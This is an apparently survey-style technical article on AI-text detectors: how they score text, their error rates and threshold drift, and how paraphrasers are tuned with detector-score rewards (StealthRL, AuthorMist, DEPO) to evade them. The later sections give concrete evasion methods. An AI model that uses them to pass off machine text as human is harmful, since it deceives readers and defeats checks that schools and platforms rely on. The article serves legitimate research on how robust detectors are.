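# Transfer between AI-text detectors: when a paraphraser tuned against one detector evades another

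## What is an AI-text detector, and how is evasion measured?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a passage. It gives each passage a numerical score, and passages that score above a chosen cut-off count as machine-written. Researchers build detectors mostly to catch plagiarism, fake product reviews, bots and disinformation.

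The obvious way to evade a detector is to reword the text. A paraphraser is a language model that changes the wording while roughly keeping the meaning. A developer can tune the paraphraser against a detector by scoring its rewrites with that detector and adjusting its weights to favour the ones that score low. The tuned paraphraser may evade that detector thoroughly. Whether it also evades a detector that was not used in the tuning may depend a good deal on how the two detectors work.

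### Supervised detectors

A supervised detector is a classifier. Its developers collect texts whose origin they know, label each one human or machine, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. They usually start with a network that has already learned the regularities of language from a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on the labelled examples.

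OpenAI built an early and much-reused detector for its text generator GPT-2, which it released in stages in 2019, smallest version first, partly to give others time to prepare for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the detector, which accompanied the largest version. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a non-generative network trained to fill in masked words, to distinguish GPT-2 output from WebText, a collection of web pages. The detector classified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also published the detector's code, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that adversaries could use it to get better at evasion.

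*MAGE* (2023) trained its classifier on the output of 27 models, rather than a single family such as GPT-2. The classifier used Longformer, a network designed for long documents, which outperformed RoBERTa and two other base models. It distinguished human from machine text almost perfectly when the test texts came from the same mix of topics and models as the training data.

The third supervised detector that matters here is RADAR. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) started from the large version of RoBERTa and 160,000 web documents. To produce the machine-written half of the data, they gave a language model the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document and had it continue the text. They repeated this with eight different language models, so RADAR is strictly speaking a training method that produced eight detectors. The method is distinctive because it trains the detector alongside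 a paraphraser that is learning to evade it.

### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector doesn't need labelled examples. It uses a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text, to measure how probable the tokens in a passage were. Machine text tends to be more probable under the model than human text.

On its own, this works only moderately well. Solaiman and colleagues tried the simplest version, a cut-off on the passage's total probability, and got 83% to 85% accuracy on GPT-2 output. A basic word-counting classifier caught the same kind of output 93% to 97% of the time. Later methods mostly try to correct the raw probability.

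In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) examined three quantities for each word: its probability, its rank in the model's list of candidates, and the entropy of the list, which measures how evenly the model spread probability across the candidates. They assumed that text generators choose words from the top of the list because this produces fluent prose, and found that human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 candidates 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. GLTR is a visual aid for people that colours each word by rank (green for the top 10, then yellow, red and purple). In a test with 35 students, it raised their accuracy from 54% to 72%.

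People class GLTR as a zero-shot detector, and its features need no labels, but the decision rule applied to them often uses some. When Gehrmann and colleagues tested their features automatically, they fed the rank counts to a logistic regression trained on labelled texts. *MAGE* did the same, as did *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) when it reran the MAGE baselines.

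Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, asks of each word how it compares with the alternatives at that spot. Write the passage as $x = x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $p$ be the language model that does the scoring. The statistic is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \log p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $x_{<j}$ stands for everything before position $j$. To get $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$, keep the original passage fixed as context and redraw the token at every position from a sampling model, which may be $p$ itself. Do this many times (10,000 by default) and score each set of replacements with $p$. Their average log-probability is $\tilde\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\tilde\sigma$. So $d$ says how many standard deviations the real wording lies above what the model would have come up with at random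 in the same places. Bao and colleagues found machine texts hovering around 3 and human texts close to 0.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three candidates for the next word. The log-probability of a word drawn at random from this distribution averages about −0.80. The most likely word has a log-probability of −0.36, so choosing it adds 0.45 to the numerator. The least likely has −2.30, so choosing it subtracts 1.50. Choosing words in proportion to the model's probabilities would give an average of zero. A high score therefore means that the text consistently favours the more likely words, which is GLTR's premise corrected for how predictable each position was.

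Usually nobody knows which model wrote a suspicious text, so the scoring model is a stand-in for that model. This works to the extent that language models resemble one another. Bao and colleagues argue that they do, because all were trained on huge amounts of human writing.

Binoculars makes a similar correction with two models. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) motivates it with the "capybara problem". If a user asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain word combinations that look very improbable to anyone who hasn't seen the request. A detector that relies on raw probability mistakes the answer for human writing because it doesn't account for how improbable any text on that subject would look.

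Their remedy is a ratio. Call one model the performer, $P$, and a close relative of it the observer, $O$. For a text $s$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_P(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}),$$

$$\log \mathrm{XPPL}_{O,P}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} O(v \mid s_{<i})\,\log P(v \mid s_{<i}),$$

$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_P(s)}{\log \mathrm{XPPL}_{O,P}(s)}.$$

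The first line is the log-perplexity, the average improbability of the words that appear in the text. The second, the cross-perplexity, runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and measures how improbable the observer's predictions are under the performer's probabilities, which gives the baseline for that context. By default, Hans and colleagues use two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon, with the instruction-tuned one as performer. On the capybara passage, the log-perplexity was 2.20, well above their average for human text, but the ratio was 0.73. Binoculars classifies text below 0.901 as machine-written, so it got this passage right.

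Detectors are harder to compare because their scores don't all run in the same direction. A low Binoculars score indicates machine-written text, and RADAR's raw output is the probability that a text is human-written. Papers normally reverse such scores. For example, *DACTYL* (2025) and *CrisisFake* (2026) both multiply Binoculars scores by −1. From here on, a higher score always means that a text is more likely to be machine-written.

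A third kind, the watermark detector, looks for a statistical mark that some operators make their generators add while producing text, for example by favouring one list of words over another. It only works on text from those generators.

### The corpora

A detector's behaviour depends on the texts used to train and test it, and the same few collections are used for both.

The GPT-2 output dataset is the oldest of them. OpenAI published it in May 2019, with samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 and from WebText.

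*MAGE* is much broader. It takes human writing from ten existing datasets that cover seven kinds of task, among them news articles, Reddit arguments, stories and scientific abstracts. Its machine texts come from 27 models, which mostly continued a human text from its first 30 words. Across all splits, it contains about 154,000 human and 294,000 machine texts.

*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023), which also appeared in May, goes beyond English to cover seven languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, English, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu. Its machine texts come from six generators, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The English part draws on Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, preprint abstracts and peer reviews, and the matched human and machine texts total 147,895.

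*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is by far the largest detector benchmark. It starts with 14,971 human documents from eight domains, including news, recipes, poetry and book summaries. Eleven models wrote a counterpart to each document, under up to four settings for how the model picks its words, which produced 509,014 machine texts. Applying 11 attacks, from misspellings and swapped look-alike letters to paraphrasing, brings the total to about 6.3 million. The assumed attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets one try, so the paraphrases are made without detector feedback. Doing well against them therefore doesn't show that a detector can withstand a paraphraser tuned to evade it.

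### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Here are scores from an imaginary detector for ten human texts, ten machine texts, and the same machine texts after a paraphraser rewrote them. Each row is sorted from lowest to highest.

| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.72 |
| Machine, original | 0.35, 0.55, 0.64, 0.75, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 |
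| Machine, rewritten | 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.60, 0.74, 0.81 |

The detector flags a text if its score reaches a cut-off called the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, it wrongly flags one of the ten human texts, the one that scored 0.72, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. It flags nine of the ten original machine texts, so the true positive rate (TPR), the share of machine texts it catches, is 90%. After the rewrite it flags only four, and the TPR falls to 40%.

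Papers on attacks often report the complement of this last number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked machine texts that the detector labels human at a stated threshold. In the example it is 60%. One of the ten machine texts was already below the threshold, so it would have counted as a success without any attack.

All these figures depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.73, which is high enough that no human text gets flagged, the same texts with the same scores give a TPR of 70% before the rewrite and 20% after, for an attack success rate of 80%. An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without its threshold or the false positive rate that the threshold implies.

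For this reason, careful researchers fix the false positive rate (FPR) first. They choose a threshold that flags a set share of human texts, then report the share of machine texts it catches, called the true positive rate (TPR). The FPR they choose depends on how bad they think it is to accuse an innocent writer. Given 10,000 honest essays, an FPR of 5% means 500 false accusations, 1% means 100, and 0.01% means one. Dugan and colleagues use 5%, while Hans and colleagues go down to 0.01%, the lowest rate they could measure with confidence. A common choice between these is to report TPR at 1% FPR. Bao and colleagues report a TPR of 80% for ChatGPT text at that rate.

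Ten human texts are far too few to measure a low false positive rate, since the lowest rate above zero they can show is 10%. Detecting a 1% rate takes at least a hundred texts, and a stable estimate takes many more. Some detectors also can't reach a low false positive rate at any threshold. On the RAID benchmark, the rate for the commercial detector ZeroGPT never fell below 16.9%.

AUC (area under the curve, called AUROC in many papers) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0 and chance is 0.5. With ten texts of each kind, there are 100 pairs to compare. If the machine text scores higher in 95 pairs before the rewrite and 70 after it, the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.70.

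AUC values well below 0.5 do occur. They indicate reversed separation, in which the attacked texts tend to score lower than human writing. Suppose the rewrite had pushed the scores of all ten machine texts down to between 0.01 and 0.04, below every human text. The attack success rate would be 100% and the AUC would be zero, but anyone who looked for suspiciously low scores could pick out every rewritten text.

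An AUC summarises all thresholds, including those nobody would use. Hans and colleagues object to reporting it alone because in their tests it was often only weakly related to the catch rate at FPRs below 1%. It also doesn't measure how well the threshold in use performs. The *MAGE* classifier still had an AUC of 0.93 on kinds of writing missing from its training data, but it labelled 62% of the human texts as machine-written.

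### Tuning detector, test detector, held-out detector

So far the example has one detector. Studies of transfer need at least two, and they play different parts.

The tuning detector is the detector whose scores guided the paraphraser. A paraphraser whose weights were tuned on those scores is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a model that has learned to earn a reward, which here is a low detector score. A test detector is any detector used to evaluate the finished paraphrases. It can be the tuning detector itself, and many papers start with that test. If the table above came from the tuning detector, a fall from 90% to 40% would show little more than that the tuning had worked.

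A held-out detector is a test detector that played no part in the tuning. Transfer is the drop in its detection rate caused by the tuning, excluding the drop from rewording alone, which already lowers scores on many detectors. Suppose a held-out detector catches 85% of some machine texts in their original form, 70% after a plain paraphrase, and 45% after the tuned policy rewrites them (these numbers are also invented). The total drop is 40 percentage points, but the plain paraphrase accounts for 15 of them, so the transfer is 25 points.

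A held-out detector can still be similar to the one a policy was tuned against. The larger version of OpenAI's classifier and RADAR both start from RoBERTa-large, and both were trained on human writing from similar collections of web pages. If a policy tuned against one of them also evades the other, that is weaker evidence of general evasion than if it evades Binoculars, which uses a different base model and no labelled training text.

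If each detector relied on its own quirks, a policy could learn to evade the tuning detector without evading the others, but if they all measured the same underlying property of machine text in different ways, evading one would make it much easier to evade the others. The detectors described here overlap in some respects (base models, human texts, the use of token probabilities) and differ in others, so neither extreme looks likely from their design alone, and transfer has to be measured for each pair.

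## What does a detector miss before anyone attacks it?

Detectors miss plenty of machine text that nobody has tried to disguise. The miss rate depends largely on how closely the text resembles the corpus used to build the detector. Researchers studying transfer need to know this rate, because text the detector would have missed anyway also gets counted as a successful attack.

When a detector misses AI-written text that nobody has tried to disguise, the usual cause is distribution shift, which means that the texts it is run on differ systematically from those in its training corpus. For example, a newer language model may have written them, or they may be film reviews when the corpus was mostly news.

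### What a supervised detector learns

Training rewards a classifier for separating the human and machine texts in its corpus, whichever features it uses. If the human texts are mostly Reddit posts and the machine texts mostly encyclopedia entries, the classifier can separate them by topic. If the machine texts are shorter, it can use length, and if a single model wrote them all, it can use phrases that model uses often. These differences may not hold for new texts.

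*MAGE* found such shortcuts even when it compared texts of the same kind. Within one domain and with one generator, human and machine texts differed noticeably in their use of dates and ordinal numbers, so a classifier could partly separate them by those features alone. The differences shrank as the data covered more domains and generators. As a result, the AUC of FastText, a simple classifier built on word statistics, fell from 0.98 in the narrow setting to 0.83 on the full mix and 0.74 on generators it hadn't seen. The Longformer classifier scored 0.99 on the full mix and 0.95 on unseen generators.

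### The MAGE and RAID tests

*MAGE* tested detection of unseen generators by training on six of its seven model families and testing on the seventh, repeating this for each family. The Longformer classifier caught 90% of the machine texts, compared with 98% when trained on every family. It did worst on OpenAI's models and Google's FLAN-T5.

On unseen domains, the classifier instead mistook human texts for machine ones. When one of the ten human datasets was left out of training, it still caught 99% of the machine texts from that domain but also flagged 62% of the human ones. It did worst on short stories and news, which have fairly predictable wording. The human texts it got wrong were about as predictable as the machine texts it got right. The same thing happened on a harder test, which paired human texts from four new datasets with news, dialogues, medical answers and film reviews written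 by GPT-4. The classifier caught 99% of GPT-4's texts but flagged nearly half of the human ones.

RAID tested 12 already trained detectors, with each one's threshold set to flag 5% of RAID's human texts, so poor generalisation showed up as missed machine text. The larger version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, whose machine-written training examples all came from GPT-2, caught 96.3% of GPT-2 texts, 53.7% of ChatGPT texts and 33.8% of GPT-4 texts. The smaller version was worse on GPT-2 (84.0%) but better on GPT-4 (42.4%), so the larger one seems to have used its extra capacity to fit GPT-2 more closely. Detection also varied by genre. RADAR, another of the detectors, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews.

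Zero-shot detectors have no training corpus to go out of date, and in RAID they performed better on new generators. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT texts and 91.9% of GPT-4 texts. But these detectors rely on generators favouring likely words, and ordinary settings can change that without any attack. One is the repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words that have already appeared. Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely word, but only 0.1% of those that the smaller model Mistral 7B wrote by drawing words at random with a repetition penalty.

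Paraphrasing can also make text easier to detect. When Dugan and colleagues paraphrased the RAID texts with a version of T5, an older Google model, the larger RoBERTa detector's detection rate rose from 56.7% to 72.9%. They suspect that T5's wording resembles GPT-2's, since the two models date from the same period and trained on similar data. If so, the paraphrasing may have moved the texts closer to the detector's training data.

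### Newer generators

Both benchmarks stop at GPT-4, but tests from 2026 with later models also show that detection depends on the pairing of detector and generator. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers, trained on different corpora, on text from models absent from both corpora. The first missed 23.25% of texts from GPT-5.2 but only 0.43% from Gemini 3 Pro. The second missed 3.42% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18.40% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. The test contained no human texts, so it can't show how many false alarms come with these catch rates, but it's hard to see what else besides the training data would make the two classifiers fail on opposite models.

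The obvious fix, adding the new generator to the training data, has had mixed results. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) trained detectors on essays from one GPT model at a time. Detectors trained on other GPT models generally struggled with GPT-5 and o4-mini, and detectors trained on either of these two did poorly on the others. A single detector trained on all of the models performed very well on each of them. In *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), the detector classified unseen text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 89% and 92% accuracy but reached only 69% for GPT-5, and adding GPT-5 to the training data didn't fully close the gap.

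Detectors sometimes catch text from models they weren't trained on. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) trained a classifier on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA output and reported that it caught every Claude text in a test of 11,658 samples. The reported precision implies that the classifier flagged about 3% of the human texts, which is a respectable rate. But those texts all came from one web collection, so the rate is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other kinds of human writing.

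Text from newer models may also be harder to tell from human writing, whatever the detector was trained on. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used chatbots as detectors, and their average accuracy was 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B and 72.8% on text from Claude Opus 4.7. That gap is modest, and detectors can fail even when no frontier model is involved. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), which left models such as GPT-4 for future work, every fine-tuned classifier had an AUC of at least 0.994 on familiar data but did worse in a new domain.

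### Threshold drift

Some of these failures are less serious than they look, because a detector may still rank unfamiliar machine texts above human ones even when all the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. With this threshold drift, a threshold chosen on one corpus gives a different false positive rate on another.

Suppose the imaginary detector from the previous section, with its threshold of 0.50, is used in a new domain where every score moves 30% of the way towards 1, so that 0.31 becomes 0.517. The texts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the detector now flags four of the ten human texts instead of one, and all ten original machine texts instead of nine.

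This is roughly what happened to the *MAGE* classifier on unseen domains, where its AUC was still 0.93. Resetting the threshold with 0.1% of the in-domain data, which was four texts for one dataset, raised the share of human texts it classified correctly from 38% to 83% and lowered the share of machine texts it caught from 99% to 81%. That is a big improvement for so little data, but a school still couldn't use a detector that flags 17% of human texts as machine-written. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.995 on a new corpus but its default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong.

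Default thresholds are generally a poor guide because a score of 0.5 means different things for different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.5 flags 2.91% of the human texts in RAID with the larger RoBERTa detector, 3.48% with RADAR, 23.2% with Fast-DetectGPT and 99.3% with GLTR.

A detector's threshold keeps its intended false positive rate only when the human texts resemble those used to set it. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set its zero-shot detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts in an English corpus, then applied the same threshold to eight languages. The false positive rate exceeded 5% in seven of them and reached 11.82% in Spanish. Length has a similar effect. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human passages at a threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token ones. Plain log-likelihood, with its threshold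 set the same way, flagged only 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average rate back to 5%, but none of the three detectors tested then caught 80% of machine texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

Correcting the threshold can also reveal that a detector misses much of the text from unfamiliar generators. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) studied a supervised detector for Kazakh that, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 9.5% of human texts and 21.7% of 50-word human passages. A stricter threshold, set on human texts the detector hadn't trained on, reduced these rates to 1.3% and 2.3%. Detection of familiar generators barely changed, staying above 95%. For KazLLM, a generator missing from the training data, detection fell from 77.8% to 33.3%, so the earlier rate had depended largely on a threshold that also flagged many human texts.

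*IdeaLens* (2026) sets its threshold on 80,000 human documents, but because of this drift it also reports the false positive rate measured on the human texts in each new test.

### Baselines in a transfer experiment

An attack study can show how many machine texts the detectors would have missed anyway by running them on the texts before modification. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for five detectors in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, before testing a paraphraser tuned against one of them. Each cell below gives the share of unattacked machine texts that a detector missed, followed by how far its AUC was from 0.5.

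| Detector | MAGE texts | M4 texts | RAID texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE classifier | 1% / 0.49 | 2% / 0.47 | 0% / 0.46 |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, large) | 32% / 0.32 | 84% / 0.03 | 30% / 0.27 |
| RADAR | 28% / 0.22 | 36% / 0.14 | 10% / 0.46 |
| Binoculars | 47% / 0.19 | 93% / 0.08 | 6% / 0.48 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% / 0.15 | 74% / 0.01 | 3% / 0.49 |

Measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, the MAGE classifier separated human from AI text well on all three corpora. RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT were both close to guessing on M4, although Fast-DetectGPT was almost perfect on RAID.

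A high attack success rate can mean very little if the detector already missed most of the original texts. On M4, RoBERTa missed 84% of the originals and 83% of the versions rewritten by the tuned paraphraser. Even the 16% of originals that it flagged are weak evidence of detection, because a detector with an AUC near 0.5 probably flags a similar share of human texts. The MAGE classifier's miss rate on the same corpus rose from 2% to 70%, so the attack affected it far more despite a lower success rate.

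The thresholds behind the table differ. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for the three supervised detectors and did not report the false positive rate at that threshold. On RAID, the *Who Writes What* figures suggest a false positive rate of about 3% for RoBERTa and RADAR. The MAGE classifier's near-zero miss rates are partly due to a low threshold. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of human texts, its miss rate on MAGE texts rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, which is still a strong result on its home corpus.

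The zero-shot detectors' thresholds were set separately on each corpus, using 500 human and 500 machine texts and choosing the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. Threshold drift therefore can't explain much of their poor performance on M4, but the choice of scoring model might. The version of Binoculars tested used two GPT-2 models instead of the default Falcon pair, making it lighter and possibly weaker than the one Hans and colleagues designed. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* reports that replacing its detector's scoring model, Falcon-7B, with the instruction-tuned version lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.80 on the same texts.

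The MAGE baselines, at least, appear reproducible. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) ran four of these five detectors (all but RADAR) on unattacked MAGE texts and reported an average AUC of 0.79. The table gives the same average for those four, assuming every AUC in it is above 0.5.

Results on RAID are less consistent. Wang and colleagues drew another set of RAID texts for a second experiment. RoBERTa's miss rate on unattacked machine texts rose from 30% on the first set to 54% on the second, and RADAR's rose from 10% to 44%. With 1,600 machine texts in a sample, chance can't explain gaps that large, so the two sets probably contain different mixes of generators, domains or generation settings. An attack that got 80% of texts past RADAR would have raised its miss rate by 70 percentage points on the first set and 36 on the second.

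## How is a paraphraser tuned against one detector?

There are two ways to use a detector's scores to evade it. In guided search, the detector scores possible continuations as the paraphraser writes, and the search keeps the lowest-scoring one. Policy tuning uses the scores to adjust the paraphraser's weights beforehand, so the tuned paraphraser can rewrite new texts without running a detector. Both methods need only the detector's scores, not its code.

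### The attacks of 2023

The paraphrasing attacks that appeared in March 2023 used no detector feedback. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a paraphraser called DIPPER on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels. Two translators of the same paragraph say roughly the same thing in different words, so the model learned to reword text.

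The paraphraser still worked very well against DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT. DetectGPT measures how much less probable a passage becomes when its wording changes slightly. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70.3% of GPT-2 texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing. OpenAI's text classifier was already weak, and its detection rate fell only from 21.6% to 14.8%. The detection rate of a third detector, RankGen, rose from 13.5% to 28.5%.

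*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) paraphrased text repeatedly. This cut accuracy from 100% to below 60% for one detector designed to withstand paraphrasing. The paraphrasers again used no feedback from a detector.

Researchers began using detector feedback in training soon afterwards. In April 2023, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023), in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, fine-tuned a text generator with a critic's output as part of its training objective, and the generated text evaded detection. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, had Llama-2 write two continuations of the same opening, marked as preferred the one that a detector scored as more human, and tuned the model on many such pairs. The AUC of the larger OpenAI RoBERTa detector fell from 0.84 to 0.63. However, they tuned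 the model that writes the text, not a paraphraser. They also tried using detector scores directly as rewards and got much worse results. The later paraphrasers do use the scores directly, with a different learning method.

### Guided search

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the detector's scores to choose each token, without changing the paraphraser's weights. At each step, the method adds each of the paraphraser's likely next tokens to the text so far, scores the results with the detector, and keeps the token that gives the lowest score.

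Suppose the paraphrase so far reads "The results" and the likely next words are "show", "suggest" and "point". If the detector scores the text with each word added at 0.81, 0.74 and 0.52, the search keeps "point" because it has the lowest score, even if the paraphraser would normally have written "show". The search looks only one token ahead, so it can still produce a sentence that the detector scores highly. The text stays readable because every candidate is one of the paraphraser's likely next words. Only the instruction to paraphrase helps preserve the meaning.

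Results for this attack are hard to compare across papers because later authors ran a different version of it. Ranganath and Ramesh, and also Wang and colleagues, had a model write four complete paraphrases and used detector scores to choose among them. This gives the detector far less influence than the original method, which uses detector scores to choose every token, so the modest results in those two papers are weak evidence about how well the original works.

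### The score as a reward

In policy tuning, the paraphraser rewrites a machine text $x$ as $y$, and the tuning detector gives $y$ a probability $p(y)$ of being machine-written. The evasion reward is

$$r_{\text{det}}(y) = 1 - p(y).$$

The paraphraser's reward is one minus the detector's probability that the rewrite is AI-generated, so a rewrite that scores 0.90 gets a reward of 0.10. Zero-shot detectors don't produce probabilities, so Ranganath and Ramesh first map Fast-DetectGPT's score to the range from 0 to 1.

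This reward alone has an obvious loophole, since a policy could earn it by replacing the text with something unrelated that happens to score low. One safeguard is a similarity term $s(x,y)$, which is high when the rewrite resembles the original in meaning. Another is a penalty for drifting away from the original paraphraser. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the untuned model, the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

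$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This penalty is zero when the tuned model behaves identically to the original, and it grows as the tuned model favours texts that the original would rarely write. If the penalty is too weak, the output can drift off topic. One model that Nicks and colleagues tuned against the commercial detector GPTZero lowered the detector's AUC to 0.06, but one of its samples began as a neuroimaging abstract and then switched to British Army battalions in Singapore.

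*AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) relies on the drift penalty alone. Wang and colleagues group it with the methods that combine evasion and similarity in one reward, but the reward formula in *AuthorMist* contains only detector scores.

AuthorMist's results also depend on more than the tuned policy. For each text, it generates several candidates and picks the one with the lowest average detector score. The description of this search doesn't list the detectors in the average. If they included any besides the tuning detector, those weren't really held out. StealthRL avoids this problem by writing only one paraphrase per text, without running any detector on it before the test.

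### A fixed weight or a constraint

Ranganath and Ramesh add evasion and similarity together:

$$R(x,y) = a\,\bigl(1 - p(y)\bigr) + b\,s(x,y).$$

They fix the weights $a$ and $b$ before training, with most of the weight on evasion. The similarity term $s$ compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. The weights don't directly determine how much similarity the policy will give up for a lower detector score, partly because the training procedure keeps rescaling the evasion part.

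StealthRL was rewarded for keeping its rewrites similar to the originals in embedding space, and their average similarity was 0.901, against 0.974 for a plain paraphrase. Ranganath and Ramesh also used a separate model to estimate whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other, a measure that wasn't in the reward. StealthRL scored only 0.316 on this measure, against 0.967 for the plain paraphrase, so it preserved meaning much less well than it preserved embedding similarity.

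Wang and colleagues changed both the similarity measure and how it enters the objective. Their measure, BERTScore, matches the two texts token by token. In one check, they took a sentence in which Alicia gives Marcus a camera and swapped the names. Similarity between whole-sentence embeddings fell by 0.32% and BERTScore by 8.27%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but 0.32% is a very small drop for a change that reverses who gives the camera to whom.

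Their method, DEPO, makes similarity a condition instead of part of the reward. The policy should

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[1 - p(y)] - c\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}[s(x,y)] \ge \tau,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the drift penalty and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable average similarity. To enforce this, DEPO adds $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[s(x,y)] - \tau)$ to the objective and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each step $t$:

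$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t - \eta\,(\bar{s} - \tau)\bigr).$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity of the latest rewrites and $\eta$ is a step size. With invented values of $\tau = 0.80$, $\eta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.50$, an average similarity of 0.75 raises the multiplier to 0.60, so similarity counts for more in the next update. If the average then rises to 0.83, the multiplier drops to 0.54. The condition applies to the average, so individual rewrites can still fall well below the floor.

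Wang and colleagues compared these objectives using the MAGE classifier as both tuning detector and test detector, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Objective | Attack success rate | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase, no tuning | 3% | 0.854 |
| Evasion only | 90% | 0.798 |
| Fixed sum, low weight on similarity | 91% | 0.805 |
| Fixed sum, medium weight | 77% | 0.834 |
| Fixed sum, higher weight | 35% | 0.837 |
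| DEPO | 73% | 0.857 |
| Similarity only | 1% | 0.993 |

The plain paraphrase and DEPO are equally close to the originals by this measure, so the rise from 3% to 73% doesn't come from looser rewriting. The fixed weights were hard to control. Going from the medium to the higher weight more than halved the success rate and gained almost no similarity, although some of that may be chance variation between training runs. DEPO's result depends heavily on the floor. When Wang and colleagues raised it by 0.05, the average evasion reward fell from 0.707 to 0.019, so the policy hardly evaded the detector anymore.

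### One update on four rewrites

AuthorMist, StealthRL and DEPO all learn by comparing several rewrites of the same text. The policy samples a group of them, and each gets an advantage, which says how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. (David and Gervais subtract the average but don't divide.) The update then makes the wording of rewrites with a positive advantage more likely and that of the others less likely.

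The four rewrites below are invented, and the reward is simplified to measure only evasion. The paraphraser is tuned against detector A. Detector B is held out of tuning, and its scores are included only for comparison.

| Rewrite | Score from A | Reward | Advantage | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.56 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.56 | 0.80 |
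| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.30 | 0.70 |

The average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.27. The update makes the policy more likely to produce rewrites like 3 and 4 and less likely to produce ones like 2. Rewrite 2 would have evaded B almost completely, but B's scores have no effect on the update. Ranganath and Ramesh also gave their policy no human-written texts during tuning, so everything it learned about seeming human came from detector scores.

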